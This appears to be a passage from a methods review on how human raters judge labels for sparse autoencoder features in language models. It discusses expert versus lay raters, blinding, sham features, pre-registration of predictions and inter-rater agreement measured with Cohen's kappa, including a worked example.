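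The same knowledge can help an expert explain away a real exception. In the DNA case, removing the feature made the model worse at predicting the strings that followed, which is evidence that didn't depend on anyone's reading of the examples.

Comparisons between expert and lay raters on language-model features are hard to find, and the closest ones use images. In Zimmermann and colleagues' test with covered patches, the two experts scored between one and six percentage points higher than crowd workers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used 16 students with no specialist knowledge of interpretability as raters, to reduce possible author bias. The students rated image features by the same procedure as the researchers. Most people can recognise what a photograph shows, so we can learn little from either study about features for code, medicine or proteins.

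Studies of text features have generally used one kind of rater. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read the labels of 30 features from a medical search model and judged whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages (90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 97%). The researchers chose these features from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result doesn't apply to typical features. It also doesn't show that medical training was necessary, since a reader without it might do just as well if the task were to tell a passage about kidneys from one about fractures.

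In *C²R* (2026), three annotators with high-school-level English wrote labels and predicted activity for 30 Gemma-2-2B features. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. Ordinary readers can evidently do the task much as a language model does, but this agreement doesn't show that their labels are correct. Kim and colleagues used only interpretability researchers because they thought that diagnosing labels required substantial knowledge of the field, and they still gave these researchers a 30-minute tutorial.

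The experts in Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit knew about interpretability, which is different from knowing the subject a feature relates to. Their labels still scored worse than Delphi's, though the scorer may have been inaccurate. A programmer or doctor with no interest in neural networks might judge some features better, but none of these studies tests that.

Experts may also see what their theories predict. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* examines expert-written labels that often mention grammatical number, including 101 features that share the label "plural nouns". The experts may have chosen many features connected with number, or they may have been quick to see number in whatever they read. The labels alone are not enough to tell which.

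But experts don't always find what they expect. Bricken and colleagues said they hadn't expected the hundreds of features they found for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics. A single feature for "the" and another for physics would have been more intuitive.

### Hiding the source and the label

Blinding is now fairly common in studies that compare SAEs. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters judged 150 features from Pythia and seven judged 192 from Gemma, in random order and without knowing which SAE or layer each came from. Because of a software problem, the raters judged Gemma's attention features separately and knew where those came from. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) used five raters and 81 SAEs, and found that three SAE designs were about equally interpretable.

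These studies don't measure how much blinding changed the ratings. Blinding should keep raters from favouring a new method, but it doesn't stop them from expecting a feature to have a meaning. A rater who sees patterns everywhere will see them in every SAE, so the comparison between designs could still be fair even if all the totals were too high.

Raters should also form their own view before they see a proposed label. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image classifiers, participants who saw an explanation tended to believe that the classifier was right even when it was wrong. A proposed label could have a similar effect on someone reading a feature's examples. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), which labels parts of a reward model, five annotators rated how coherent the top examples were before they saw the machine-written description. That order seems sensible,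 though the study doesn't test whether it changed the ratings.

### Mixing in sham features

Researchers could also run the random-text test on people by mixing sets of randomly marked excerpts in with the real features. If raters don't know which sets are random, their answers to those sets show how often they find patterns where there are none. In a similar design from psychology, *No common factor for illusory percepts* mixed pure noise with images containing faces or letters, some easy to detect and some hard.

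Suppose that raters report a pattern in 80% of real features and in 34% of shams. (The second figure is borrowed from the faces experiment, and nobody should expect it to be the same for text.) If raters never miss a real pattern, and treat real features without a pattern as they treat shams, the share $s$ of real features without a pattern follows from

$$0.80 = (1-s) + 0.34\,s$$

which gives $s \approx 0.30$. About 13% of the labels on real features would then be invented. Without shams, the same 80% could mean anything from no invented labels to a large number of them.

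None of the rating studies above reports using shams in this way. The neurons in Bricken and colleagues' evaluation served a related purpose, but a neuron may have a real meaning, so finding a pattern in one isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Predicting before looking

If raters write down a label and then predict where the feature will be active before they see the answers, they can't adjust the label to fit. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants did this for two image features. They named the concept from five strongly activating images, then estimated the feature's activity in 16 patches of each of ten images, half strongly activating and half random.

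This took participants 25 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need about 3,400 hours for an SAE with 16,384 features, so the method is practical only for a sample of features. The features responded to tree branches and bodies of water, which are unusually easy to name. The result also depends on the choice of test examples, as it does with automated scores.

### Measuring agreement

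A second rater is useful only if the two raters work separately. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the researchers inspected 30 features per SAE together, so each feature received a single joint judgement. They warn that raters may be overconfident about a feature that has several meanings, or miss abstract features.

Independent raters also need to judge the same features. In the Pythia and Gemma ratings, each feature had only one rater, so nobody could calculate agreement. The usual statistic for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

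$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater kept their totals of passes and fails but assigned them at random.

For *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers independently rated how plausible the descriptions of 40 features were. They agreed on pass or fail for 92.5% of the features, with a kappa of 0.826. The counts below would produce both figures.

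| | Second rater: pass | Second rater: fail |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: pass | 26 | 1 |
| First rater: fail | 2 | 11 |

The first rater passes 27 of the 40 and the second passes 28, so

$$p_e = \frac{27}{40}\cdot\frac{28}{40} + \frac{13}{40}\cdot\frac{12}{40} = 0.57$$

and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.925 - 0.57}{1 - 0.57} \approx 0.826$$

If the raters had instead both passed 36 features and both failed one, with the same three disagreements, they would still have agreed on 92.5%. But $p_e$ would be 0.88 and kappa only 0.36, because two people who pass nearly everything will usually agree by chance. For the same reason, the 97.3% match in *C²R* is hard to interpret. If most of the excerpts didn't activate the feature, saying "inactive" nearly every time would produce a high match.

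A high kappa, like agreement among explainers, doesn't prove that a label is right. Raters with similar training may share expectations, so a second rater from another field would be a stronger check.

Pass-or-fail ratings don't show whether two people saw the same pattern. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) turns raters' free-form descriptions of image features into vectors and measures how widely the vectors vary. A small spread means the raters wrote similar descriptions, but they could all be wrong.

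### Letting raters say no

Most of these studies let raters answer that a feature has no clear pattern, and several also offer "maybe". Without such an option, raters would have to give every incoherent feature an invented or spurious label. But the option may not be enough on its own, since Liu and colleagues' participants reported faces in a third of the pure-noise images even though they believed that half the images contained nothing. Including shams would show how well the option works for a given group of raters.

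Raters also need somewhere to record partial doubt. In the expert-labelled collection, 70 features have notes, and 39 of those notes qualify the label with words such as "mostly" or "sometimes". One note on a "plural nouns" feature ends with "not sure if spurious", a warning that a catalogue containing only the labels would omit.
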